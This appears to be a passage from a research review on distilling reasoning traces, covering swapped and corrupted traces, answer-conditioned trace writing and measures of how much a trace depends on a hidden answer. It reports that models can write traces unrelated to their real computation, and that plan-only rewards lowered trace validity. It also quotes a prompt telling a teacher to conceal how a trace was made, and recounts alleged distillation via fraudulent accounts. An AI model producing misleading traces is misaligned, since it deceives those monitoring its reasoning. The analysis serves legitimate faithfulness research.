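The swapped student solved eight times as many Wilson mazes as the student without traces, so the irrelevant text must have helped. It may have helped only by providing more computation, since these traces can run to thousands of tokens. The experiment has no student trained on meaningless filler of the same length, which would have tested this directly.

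An older experiment did include filler. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, fine-tuned small models on common-sense questions with short rationales from a larger model. For one of the small models, GPT-2, they also replaced the rationale with a repeated placeholder token. Accuracy rose with up to about 11 placeholders, then levelled off and fell, and it never matched the accuracy with real rationales. Extra forward passes could therefore explain part of the benefit but not all of it. The rationales were only a sentence or two long, though, so the result is weak evidence about traces of several thousand tokens.

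The irrelevant traces may also have taught the student how grids work, since a search of another maze still contains neighbouring cells and correct distances. Wadhwa and colleagues found evidence that rationales can be useful as training material when they put the rationale after the answer. A student trained this way answers before it explains, so the explanation cannot help it at test time. Yet GPT-2's accuracy on one set of questions was 63.1% after training without rationales, 67.2% with rationales before the answer and 70.9% with rationales after it.

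Shuffling the words of each rationale made almost no difference to accuracy (69.6%) when the rationale came after the answer, but cut it to 34.6% when the rationale came before. Shuffled text evidently does harm when the student has to write it first and then answer with it in the input. A swapped A* trace also comes before the answer but does no such harm, perhaps because it always has the same orderly form.

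Valmeekam and colleagues also think consistency matters more than meaning. They trained students on 50,000 Wilson problems with varying shares of swapped traces. Accuracy fell when some traces were swapped, but when all were swapped, it was at least as high as with no swapped traces. This may be because a student trained on a mixture does not consistently learn either to use the trace or to ignore it.

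One possible reason the matching student does worse than the swapped student on unfamiliar mazes is that its plan causally depends on its trace, so when the search goes wrong, the plan does too. The errors are consistent with this. Across all the test sets, the first error was a break in the format in 31.1% of traces from the matching student trained on Searchformer-style mazes, compared with 4.5% for the swapped student. Editing a cell in the trace and checking whether the plan changes would test this dependence directly.

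### Longer searches

Valmeekam and colleagues doubt that even the students trained on matching traces learned A*. They trained one of these students on problems whose A* traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. On new problems in that range, it found correct plans 67.8% of the time, and 87.9% of those plans came after valid traces. On the longest problems, with A* traces of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found correct plans 16.2% of the time, and 51.8% of those came after valid traces. The researchers conclude that the student picked up the style of the algorithm but not its mechanism.

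The fall in accuracy supports that conclusion better than the fall in validity does, because a single bad operation makes a whole trace invalid. If an operation takes five tokens, as the printed format suggests, a trace of 4,250 tokens contains 850 operations. A student that got one operation in 1,300 wrong would write a fully valid trace of that length about 52% of the time. The same calculation for the shorter problems gives about one error in 3,500 operations. So the student made more errors per operation on long problems, but more than 99.9% of its operations were legal in the traces that led to correct plans. Some of the errors may have been in dead ends, where they would not affect the route. The student could therefore have used its trace even when the trace was invalid and the plan was correct.

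Trace length was an unreliable guide to how much work a problem needed. The student trained on Wilson mazes wrote longer traces for problems that took A* longer when it was tested on Wilson mazes (rank correlation 0.98), but the correlation was 0.02 on Searchformer-style mazes. Given 100 almost trivial grids with the start and goal in open space, the student solved five, and in many cases it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

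### Rewarding the plan

Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which can make a student's plans more accurate but its traces less often valid. Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded only the final plan, as in the training of R1-Zero. For the matching student trained on Searchformer-style mazes, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

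That share was likely to fall somewhat if the newly solved problems were harder. But multiplying the figures shows that the student gave a correct plan after a valid trace on 45.6% of all problems before the training and 38.7% after it, so the whole net gain in correct plans came from those that followed invalid traces.

This decline was not universal. The matching student trained on Wilson mazes improved from 79.9% to 89.6% on that kind of maze, while validity rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%. Rewarding correct plans also raised the swapped student's score from 83.3% to 99.5%, but its traces remained irrelevant to the problem, with validity still at zero. Process supervision, which scores individual steps, would at least reward valid ones.

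### The same mazes with a pretrained model

A model trained from scratch on mazes may behave differently from one pretrained on large amounts of text. To check this, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model with eight billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A* traces written as English sentences. They describe the results as preliminary evidence that their findings carry over to pretrained models.

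The results support only part of that. After training on swapped traces, the model gave correct plans for 98.0% of Wilson mazes but produced no valid traces. A pretrained model can therefore also learn to describe a search it does not perform. But the swapped traces did not improve accuracy on these mazes, since the same model trained on plans alone reached 99.7%. The researchers suggest that the model may have seen maze problems in its earlier training and needed only to learn the answer format. Because it could solve these mazes without a trace, ignoring the trace did little to reduce its accuracy.

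On harder tests, the content of the traces mattered more. Models trained on matching traces reached 99.3% accuracy on depth-first mazes, compared with 78.2% for those trained on plans alone and 76.6% for those trained on swapped traces. On Drunkard's Walk mazes, training on plans alone worked best at 61.5%, followed by matching traces at 53.4% and swapped traces at 38.1%. Swapped traces did not have the advantage they had shown in the small models.

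### Wrong reasons for right answers

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) applied the idea to ordinary questions in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*. Each question came with a passage that contained the answer. One passage listed a man's jobs with their dates, and the question asked who else had employed him while he worked at Haigazian University, in 1965 and 1966. The researchers used a simple rule to build the correct trace, which gave the type of question ("during") and the relevant fact, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. For the incorrect traces, they chose a wrong type and an irrelevant fact but kept the right answer.

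A student model trained on incorrect traces classified this as an "overlap" question and cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in February 1959. It then correctly named the History Museum of Armenia as the employer, but the fact it cited does not support that answer.

The effect on accuracy varied between datasets. CoTemp QA has questions about dates, MARCO has real search queries, and bAbI has short reasoning puzzles.

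| Student and dataset | Answers only | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp QA | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp QA | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp QA | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

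Students trained on correct traces did better than those trained on incorrect ones in four of the seven rows, so the results don't show that a trace's meaning is irrelevant. But students often answered correctly after writing a wrong trace, even when they had been trained on correct ones. On bAbI, about 72% of responses from students trained on correct traces had a right answer and a wrong trace, and only 23% had both right.

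This test was less clean than the swapped-maze test, because students trained on incorrect traces still cited the right fact quite often. On MARCO, they did so more often than students trained on correct traces (52.5% against 40.6% for Qwen3-1.7B). Among the students trained on incorrect traces, Bhambri and colleagues found no statistically significant link between correct traces and correct answers. They took this as confirmation that the two are independent, but the lack of a significant result doesn't show that there is no link.

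### What readers think of the traces

The same study asked 100 people to rate traces on a five-point scale. Each person saw five examples of one type: full traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces, explanations written afterwards, or correct traces built by the rule. People gave the full R1 traces 3.31 and the rule-built ones 4.86 for helping them understand why the model had reached its conclusion. They also rated the R1 traces as more mentally demanding, at 4.65 against 2.31. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025), an earlier paper on the same ratings, reports that the differences between these two types were statistically significant on every dimension.

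The order was nearly reversed when the traces were used for training. Three of the four student models tested scored highest after training on R1 traces, and rule-built traces gave some of the lowest scores. Readability is therefore a poor guide to which traces help a student. However, the comparison mixes several differences, since the R1 traces were long and exploratory while the rule-built ones were two sentences from a template.

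The raters also scored "faithfulness". They gave the rule-built traces 4.84 for consistency with the given facts and R1's traces 3.34. These scores measure how faithful a trace seems to a reader, because the raters saw only the passage, question, answer and trace, not how a model had reached the answer. A template that always cites the right fact would score well regardless of what the student computed.

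### Which kinds of damage matter

A trace that ends in a wrong answer is much less damaged than a swapped one. *Shape of Thought* found that training on traces with wrong answers can improve a student. It compared them with correct traces from the same teacher and with solutions that people had written. On grade-school mathematics, Gemma-2-2B scored 29% after training on the human solutions, 38% on correct traces and 40% on traces with wrong answers. On harder competition problems, the scores were 17%, 23% and 19% respectively. On Countdown, a puzzle that needs an exact sequence of arithmetic operations, there were no human solutions, and the scores were 36% on correct traces and 16% on traces with wrong answers.

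The researchers read ten wrong-answer traces from each of two teachers and judged that six from the first and seven from the second had only minor faults. Of ten correct-answer traces from each teacher, four and two were fundamentally flawed. One of these counted the ways to choose four courses by listing some combinations twice, and happened to reach the right total of 9. A wrong final answer is therefore weak evidence of how many steps are sound.

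The researchers then had the teacher write traces that were wrong throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas. Accuracy on the competition problems fell from 23% to 18% when these replaced a quarter of the correct traces, and to 8% when they replaced all of them. The content of the traces therefore affected this pretrained student's accuracy, but these scores, too, do not measure faithfulness.

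Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, damaged traces in more varied ways. They started with 4,618 traces from a reasoning model, all with correct answers, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter student on each version. The table gives the student's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the model before fine-tuning) | 56.7% |
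| Unaltered | 66.3% |
| Different traces, all with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the logical structure of a trace matters and the content of its individual steps hardly does. The preprint's subtitle was "Structure, not content, is what matters!", which the published title, *Language Models Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, omits. The subtitle overstates the result, since accuracy collapsed when every digit was random. Steps from other problems also damage a trace's content, not just its structure, because they concern the wrong problem.

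That last condition is the closest to the swapped mazes, yet it had the opposite effect and left the student worse than before fine-tuning. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues mixed steps from many problems within one trace, whereas each swapped maze trace was coherent in itself. Another is that their student was a capable model that probably already used its own written steps, so irrelevant steps could lead it to wrong answers. The maze students did not already use written steps in this way.

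After training on shuffled steps, the student also opened more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before it had written anything to reconsider. It referred to earlier calculations that did not exist. The student cannot have been expressing doubt about previous work, which makes this the clearest case here of a large pretrained model copying the language of self-correction without the process. Removing such words from the training traces lowered the student's score by only about three points, which suggests that it did not need them for most of its gain.

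### The case against reading traces as thoughts

In *Position* (2026), Kambhampati and eight colleagues, including the lead researchers of the maze and question-answering studies, urge researchers to stop describing the text before an answer as reasoning or thinking. (The self-consistency paper whose title also starts with "Position" is a different one.) They argue that the text may help the model without meaning what a reader takes it to mean. They accept that it can sometimes be meaningful, but say that this may be an accident of the training data and that users should not rely on it.

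They also see a danger in making traces more human-like. In another of the group's experiments, people who saw a trace or a summary of one were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw only the answer. They recommend checking answers directly and consider it unwise to depend on traces for safety monitoring without better evidence that the traces correspond to internal computation.

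The swapped-maze results strongly support the claim that text can be useful without meaning what it appears to mean. The evidence that traces in general are unreliable is weaker, because much of it compares trace validity with accuracy, and a weak correlation between those two does not measure faithfulness.

The paper's argument about "aha" has a similar gap. It points out that a model has no lasting internal state that the word could describe, and that the next pass differs only in having one more input token. But the pass that produced "aha" had the whole text so far as input, and whether it produced the word because it detected something there is an empirical question.

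## Learning from a writer who knew more than the student

Unlike a swapped maze trace, most composite traces concern the right problem, but the writer often had information that the student will never see, such as the answer or an instruction that the developer later removed. The training loss largely determines what the student learns from such a writer. Researchers in robotics and control worked out much of the argument years ago, and *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of self-training methods, says that language model researchers have since rediscovered it.

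### The mixture that the student learns

Let Q be the question, A the answer that the writer sees, and R the trace. The writer samples R from P(R | Q, A). The student sees only Q, so it has to give each trace one probability, S(R | Q), whatever A was. Its average loss on the question is

L = − Σ_A P(A | Q) Σ_R P(R | Q, A) log S(R | Q).

The logarithm does not depend on A, so the loss is the same as if every trace came from the single distribution

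M(R | Q) = Σ_A P(A | Q) P(R | Q, A).

This kind of loss is lowest when S equals M, so the best student reproduces a mixture of the traces the writer would produce for each possible answer, weighted by each answer's probability given the question. Sampling from this mixture gives the same results as drawing an answer from P(A | Q) and then writing a trace for it as the informed writer would.

Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove the equivalent result for single tokens. In the method they study, a student model writes a solution, and a copy of the model that can also see a reference solution gives probabilities for each next token. The student then trains to match those probabilities. Even the best student keeps a gap between its probabilities and the copy's, equal to the mutual information between the next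 token and the reference solution. This is how much the token reveals about the reference solution to someone who already has the question and the text so far.

The answer to a mathematics question follows from the question, so P(A | Q) is 1 for the right answer, and a student with unlimited computation would not need to guess. A real student can compute only so much before each token, so P(A | Q) must instead mean its best estimate of A's probability by that point. Hossain and colleagues add a similar caveat to their proof.

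The student's guess enters the trace at the first token whose probability depends on the answer A. Before that token, the writer would have used the same words for every answer, so the student can copy them without any estimate of A. At that token, the student has to choose using its own estimate. Because the writer knew A, the token was good evidence about A in the training data, and the student learns to continue as if the token settled the matter. When the student later generates the token itself, the token reflects only a guess, but the student continues in the same way and writes reasoning that supports its guess.

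A writer's success is therefore a poor guide to what a student can learn from that writer. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) constructs a task with a sequence of T binary choices and a teacher that can see how the student's whole attempt turns out. The teacher always succeeds, but its advice averages out to exactly what the student already does. Perfect training therefore leaves the student unchanged, with a success rate of 2^(1−T), or 1 in 512 for ten choices.

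### An illustration with four trains

The numbers in this example are invented. A question gives the timetables of four trains and asks which arrives first. The right answer is train C. A writer who has seen the answer begins with the decisive clue:

> The key is that train C skips the stop at Leeds, so it arrives first.

Suppose a student has trained on many traces of this form. It cannot work out four arrival times before writing its first sentence, and its immediate guess gives train C a probability of 40% and each of the others 20%. Over many runs, it opens with train C 40% of the time. It writes a fluent derivation every time, but in the other 60% of runs it opens with a fact about another train, such as that train A leaves earliest, and wrongly concludes that this train arrives first.

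A different set of traces might calculate each of the four arrival times and then compare them. If the student gets each of these five steps right 95% of the time, and any error makes the answer wrong, it succeeds in 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of runs. The writer could have known the answer when writing either set of traces.

The student with the 40% guess would pass a test of causal dependence. If an experimenter replaces its opening with "The key is that train A leaves earliest", it answers A. If the experimenter deletes the opening and lets the student guess again, the answer changes in 72% of runs, because two independent guesses agree 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 28% of the time. If the software always picks the most probable token, deletion changes nothing, but replacement still changes the answer. The answer therefore depends on the sentence about Leeds, but the student wrote that sentence because it had already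 guessed train C, so the derivation in the trace, from skipping Leeds to train C, never took place.

A planted cue could expose this. If the prompt mentioned that a professor favours train A, the student would guess A more often and write about the early departure without mentioning the professor.

A more capable student might compute all four arrival times within its layers and begin its trace with the right train 95% of the time. Its traces would then nearly always be correct, but they would still be unfaithful because they would omit the comparison it used to choose the train.

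Some evidence suggests that models settle on answers early. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that, on at least some tasks, a simple classifier can predict a model's final answer from the model's internal activity before the trace begins. Pushing the activity in the direction that the classifier uses also shifts the answer. These results do not show whether training on composite traces caused the early commitment.

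### Why the order of the trace matters

The loss pushes a student to compute a token when the question and the preceding text contain the necessary information, one forward pass is enough to compute the token, and no easier method predicts it as well. The arrival times in the longer train traces can meet these conditions. So can the final choice of train, because the four arrival times are already in the text. In the short traces, the choice comes first, before any arrival times have been written.

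Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) isolated the effect of order in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* with a puzzle that gives the student all the information needed to solve it. The question lists the connections in a star-shaped graph, where several separate paths lead out from a central point, and names a goal at the end of one path. The student has to write the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step is hard, because every later point has a single onward connection that the student can look up.

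The researchers trained several models to fit 200,000 examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models' accuracy was about 1/d, the same as guessing randomly among the d paths. When given a random first step, the models followed that path to its end almost 100% of the time in most settings, whether or not it led to the goal. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports the same chance-level accuracy.

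Bachmann and Nagarajan's explanation is that training supplies the correct earlier steps as input. The models quickly learn to look up each next point, so predicting those points no longer trains them to find the route. Only the first step still requires finding it, and getting that step right takes a whole chain of lookups, with no credit for a partly correct chain. When the researchers hid the earlier steps during training, the models learned some of the easier graphs. Reversing the target to run from the goal to the centre let even models trained from scratch solve the task, because each step became a simple lookup.

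These experiments measured accuracy, not faithfulness, but they show that a student can guess first and then continue from that guess, even when the question contains all the information it needs.

Older chat models made a similar error in ordinary language. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. Both models gave "Yes" or "No" as their first token more than 95% of the time, although the questions on primes and flights take several steps to answer. GPT-4 was right on only 16.6% of questions. For example, it said that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685. When asked about their false supporting claims separately, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own as false, and ChatGPT recognised 67%.

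When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. Zhang and colleagues attribute the models' habit of answering before explaining to the way people write, since English speakers often say yes or no first. People who do this have usually worked out the answer already, as has the informed writer of a composite trace. The study measured accuracy and whether the models contradicted themselves, so it is only indirect evidence about faithfulness.

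### Mistaking one's own choices for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the general theory. Its simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model then learns from records that include which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

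When the expert chooses the box, the model's predictions are correct. It gives each box a probability of one half, then predicts a prize once the expert has opened one. But when the model chooses, it opens a box at random and still predicts a prize with certainty, although the actual probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. The model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as if an informed expert had made it.

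Their remedy is to treat the model's own choice as an intervention, written do(a), which breaks the link between the choice and what the expert knew. In the box example,

P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2.

The distinction matters more when choices repeat. In another of their examples, a player chooses among five slot machines, the best of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. An imitator starts out giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best, then picks one at random and wins nothing. If it counts its own choice as evidence, its estimate for that machine rises to 33%, because the choice raises the estimate more than the loss lowers it. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the estimate falls to 8%. In sample runs, two of the three imitators that counted their choices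 as evidence settled on a wrong machine, while all three that treated them as interventions were mostly playing the best machine by the end.

Ortega and colleagues apply the argument to language models. In the train example, once the student has written that train C skips Leeds, it continues as if someone who knew the answer had written that sentence. Readers therefore can't tell from the confidence of the rest of the trace whether the opening was right.

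To train a model that avoids the delusion, they let the student act and then ask the expert what it would do next from there. The student learns from the expert's reply but continues from its own action. In the train example, the student writes an opening and the informed writer supplies the next words, perhaps "Wait, that train stops everywhere." Suppose the writer interrupts every wrong opening and no right ones, and the student's estimates are accurate on average. The best student then interrupts an opening about train C 60% of the time, because it gives C a 60% chance of being wrong. It does this even on this question, where C is right. Its "Wait" would show that it is uncertain, not that it has detected an error.

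### The padlock game

In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested the theory on a small transformer. The transformer had to open a padlock by setting its 15 switches to a secret code, flipping one switch per turn. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five had a new random one each time. The training games came from experts who knew the full code and never needed more than 15 moves.

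The model could learn the ten fixed settings but had no way to learn the other five, yet it played as if it had learned them all. Experts never had to try a second combination, so the model learned to predict that the lock would open after one set of flips. In a smaller version with three unknown switches, a player who flips them one after another tries only four of the eight combinations, but the model predicted success with nearly 100% probability.

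The researchers measured the delusion as the divergence between the model's predicted chance that the lock would open and the true chance. The score was 1.3863, the same as for being certain of an event that has a one-in-four chance. They then trained the model further on games it had played itself, with a failure label wherever the lock had stayed shut, and the score fell to 0.1773.

The model's success rate at opening the lock barely changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%. Training on its own games had largely corrected the model's expectations, but it could not learn the code from them. The expert games had still helped, since a model trained only on random play opened the lock 0.05% of the time.

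The correction works because the model's own flips are independent of the code. In its own games, a flip is followed by success only as often as chance allows, so the model learns the true rate. This requires real outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining a language model on its own text without such feedback would only confirm its delusions. For reasoning traces, this favours on-policy training that checks the answers. However, the padlock experiment used a toy game and measured predictions and success, not the faithfulness of a written explanation.

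### When hidden information does no harm

If the writer would produce the same trace whatever it knew, the components of the mixture are identical and the student has nothing to guess. The program that wrote the long-addition targets could have had every sum in advance, but it wrote the carries that the method requires either way. A writer who knows that train C wins can still list the four arrival times in timetable order.

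Information that does affect the trace is harmless if the student can recover it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who reacts to car horns and a self-driving system that learns from video without sound. In the simplified model, the horn depends only on the positions of the surrounding cars. A system with a full view can therefore work out when the horn would sound and match the driver perfectly, but without side cameras no policy does better than chance. The paper gives an exact criterion for when an imitator can match an expert who observed more.

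But having the information is not always enough. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's puzzle, the models guessed even though the question contained the whole graph. For a trace to be safe in this respect, the student must also be able to learn the computation that recovers the hidden information, and to finish it before the first token that reveals it. Robert and Qader use a similar rule for choosing what to show a teacher, in which information is safe if the student can reconstruct it from what it sees and harmful if the student has to assume it.

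Outside feedback also reduces this kind of error. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes drivers who slow down because a forecast warned of ice. A car that imitates them without seeing the forecast may take its own high speed as a sign that the road is clear. Vuorio and colleagues expect this delusion to be small when most of the evidence comes from how the world responds, and large when most of it comes from the expert's choices. An ordinary reasoning trace is close to the worst case, because after the question the student reads only its own text. Running code or using a calculator would give it outside evidence.

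To measure how much the hidden reference solution helps at different points, Hossain and colleagues cut off solutions by a 1.7-billion-parameter model and had the same model continue them with and without the reference. Where the original attempt had failed, the model reached the right answer 77% of the time with the reference and 37% without it. Where the original attempt had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. This suggests that a student has to guess most where it would otherwise fail, and little where it can already complete the solution. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the reference's advantage on failed attempts fell from 40 percentage points to 17.

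## Traces written with the answer in view

Developers often have questions with trusted answers but no reasoning connecting them. They can get that reasoning by giving a model both the question and the answer and asking for the steps in between. The model writing the trace therefore starts with the answer that the student model will have to find. Such traces are called answer-conditioned.

### From STaR to current prompts

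Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used answer-conditioned traces to solve a practical problem. Their method fine-tunes a model on those of its own traces that reach the right answer, so the model learns nothing from the questions it fails. They added a step called rationalisation, which makes each round of training run as follows:

1. The model attempts every question, and the researchers keep the traces that end in the right answer.
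2. For each failed question, the model tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt.
3. The researchers keep the new traces that reach that answer and delete the hint from the prompt.
4. They fine-tune the original model on both sets, and the improved model starts the next round.

The third step makes the trace composite. The researchers write that the training example looks "as if the model had come up with the rationale without the hint". One demonstration given to the model asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The rationale states that the answer should be a place where groceries go before checkout, then picks the cart without discussing the other four options.

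STaR raised the accuracy of a six-billion-parameter model to 72.5% on a set of common-sense questions, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. On sums of up to five digits, the model reached 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for one trained on answers alone, and rationalisation sped up the early gains. Addition is a favourable case, because in the schoolbook format a writer who knows the total has little room to write different steps. Zelikman and colleagues did not test whether the student's rationales were faithful.

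Researchers now ask for the same thing more openly in their prompts. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) needed traces for 2,674 chemistry questions, so they gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini each question with its correct response and asked for a concise summary of the steps leading to that response. They also told it to "start your reasoning with 'Okay, '". Many reasoning models open their traces with that word, as a person might when starting a new problem, but GPT-5-mini already had the response.

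The procedure gave usable traces for 2,408 questions. Twist and colleagues tested whether students would keep writing complete traces after fine-tuning, and they state that a complete trace need not be correct or faithful. One student wrote complete traces nearly every time, but another did so on only 22% of grade-school mathematics problems.

A prompt in *Beyond the Answer* (2026) gives a teacher a student's failed draft, some evidence documents and the correct answer. The teacher rewrites the reasoning to reach that answer. The prompt describes the answer as "a checking hint, not evidence". It also forbids the teacher to mention the supplied answer, the draft or the instructions, so the finished text leaves out most of how it was produced.

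AI companies may use such prompts on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to collect training data from its model Claude. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to "imagine and articulate the internal reasoning" behind a finished response and write it out step by step. Anthropic also says that Moonshot, another of the three, later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. This is one company's account of its competitors. Anthropic counts more than 150,000 exchanges with DeepSeek, but doesn't specify how many used this prompt or whether a released model was trained on the resulting text.

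The word "imagine" in the request is accurate because a model that explains a finished response is composing a new text. Its explanation can be very different from the original computation, as it was when Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the one.

### Measuring how much a trace depends on the answer

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measures of anchoring, its term for how much a trace depends on the answer its writer saw. Let Q be the question, A the answer and R the trace. In the paper's experiments, A is a complete chat reply, often several paragraphs long, rather than a number.

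Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the trace:

A_lex = Σ i(w) · min(r(w), a(w)) / Σ i(w) · a(w).

The sums run over content words that appear in the answer but not in the question. Here r(w) and a(w) count how often the word w occurs in the trace and in the answer, and i(w) gives more weight to rare words.

Trajectory anchoring is the amount by which seeing the answer reduces a model's uncertainty about the next token of the trace, averaged over the trace's n tokens:

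A_traj = (1/n) Σₜ [H(rₜ | Q, r₍<t₎) − H(rₜ | Q, A, r₍<t₎)].

H is entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. To save computation, Peng and colleagues take the difference at only five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Hossain and colleagues proved that a gap remains even for the best student. The measure is close to that gap, so it estimates how much of the writing a student would have to guess.

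Probabilistic anchoring runs in the other direction and measures how much the trace helps a model to predict the answer:

A_prob = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / [−ℓ(A | Q)],

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the answer, and any negative score counts as zero. If the answer costs 2 bits per token without the trace and 1.5 bits with it, the score is 0.25.

A high probabilistic score is not always a fault. A complete and valid solution to a mathematics problem makes the answer almost certain, so it should score close to 1 whoever wrote it. The measure makes more sense for chat replies, where sound reasoning allows many wordings. All three measures describe the training text and do not test the faithfulness of a student trained on it.

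### Telling the writer to hide the answer

An obvious remedy is to tell the model writing the trace not to give the answer away. Peng and colleagues tried this on requests from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots. A strong model, Qwen3-Max, wrote polished replies, and a smaller one, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrote traces leading to them. In the neutral prompt, the researchers asked for a reply followed by an explanation of the reasoning. In a second prompt, they added three times that the explanation must not reveal or hint at the reply. In a third, they threatened the model with punishment by "the Almighty Ruler" for any leak.

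The table gives scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where traces written without the answer define the low end. The last row is for a method that writes an outline first.

| How the writer was prompted | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Told to hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Told to hide it, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

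With the threat, the traces repeated fewer of the answer's words (word overlap fell by 3.3%), but their next tokens became easier to predict from the answer (trajectory anchoring rose by 10.9%).

Peng and colleagues explain this with a finding from psychology. People told not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they have to keep checking whether they are. A model told not to reveal an answer may likewise have to keep track of the answer at every token to avoid it. They describe this as a hypothesis and propose tests for future work, such as measuring the model's attention to the answer while it writes.

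A simpler possibility is that evasive wording alone increases the difference in uncertainty, even if the model was not monitoring anything. A trace that does not state its main point directly is much vaguer to a reader who has not seen the answer than to one who has.

The effect may also be small. When the researchers repeated the analysis with Qwen3-8B, the prompt with the threat raised trajectory anchoring by only 1.6%. An earlier version of the paper showed a rise on a different measure, but that rise was no longer robust once the researchers recalibrated against traces written without the answer. The results support the conclusion that telling a writer to hide the answer does not make the trace independent of it, but they are weaker evidence that it makes the trace more dependent on the answer.

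### Writing a skeleton first

Peng and colleagues' own remedy is to have the writer produce a skeleton, a numbered outline that names the operation in each step but not its result. Each line carries one of eight tags, such as PLAN, INFR (infer) or EVAL (check), and a short description. "Calculate the ratio" is allowed, but "calculate 0.5" is not. The model then writes the full trace, with one paragraph for each line. For the question about four trains, a skeleton could look like this:

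> PLAN: decide how to tell which train arrives first.
> INFR: work out when each train arrives.
> EVAL: check the times against the timetable.
> SUMM: compare the times and name the earliest train.

Nothing in this outline depends on the answer being train C. It also puts the arrival times before the choice, so a writer working from it has less opportunity to open with the stop at Leeds.

The method lowered all three scores. It does not make the trace independent of the answer, though, because the writer sees the answer at both stages. If S is the skeleton, the information that the trace carries about the answer has an upper limit of

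I(A; R | Q) ≤ I(A; S | Q) + I(A; R | Q, S).

The first term is what the skeleton passes on, and the second is whatever else enters while the model writes the full text. Peng and colleagues prove a limit only for the first term, and the limit is loose. Each tag is one of eight and can carry up to 3 bits, so the tags of a ten-step skeleton could carry up to 30 bits, while identifying a whole number between 0 and 999 takes only about 10. Real skeletons presumably carry far less than the maximum.

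Hiding the answer during the second stage could test the second term, but the researchers did not do this. They did swap in a different answer and measure how much the trace changed. Measured by content words, the change was 0.903 with the neutral prompt and 0.856 with the skeleton. Some of that change would occur in any second attempt, but the small difference between the two conditions suggests that the visible answer still influenced much of the text when the skeleton was used.

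### Students trained on these traces

Peng and colleagues tested whether lower anchoring produces better students by generating traces for 100,000 LMArena requests with a much larger model and fine-tuning several students on them. They also tested a distilled version of the skeleton method, in which a teacher first trains on examples of skeletons and traces. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

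| Training traces | Qwen3-8B, AIME | Qwen3-8B, GPQA | Qwen3-32B, AIME | Qwen3-32B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 70.0 | 58.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
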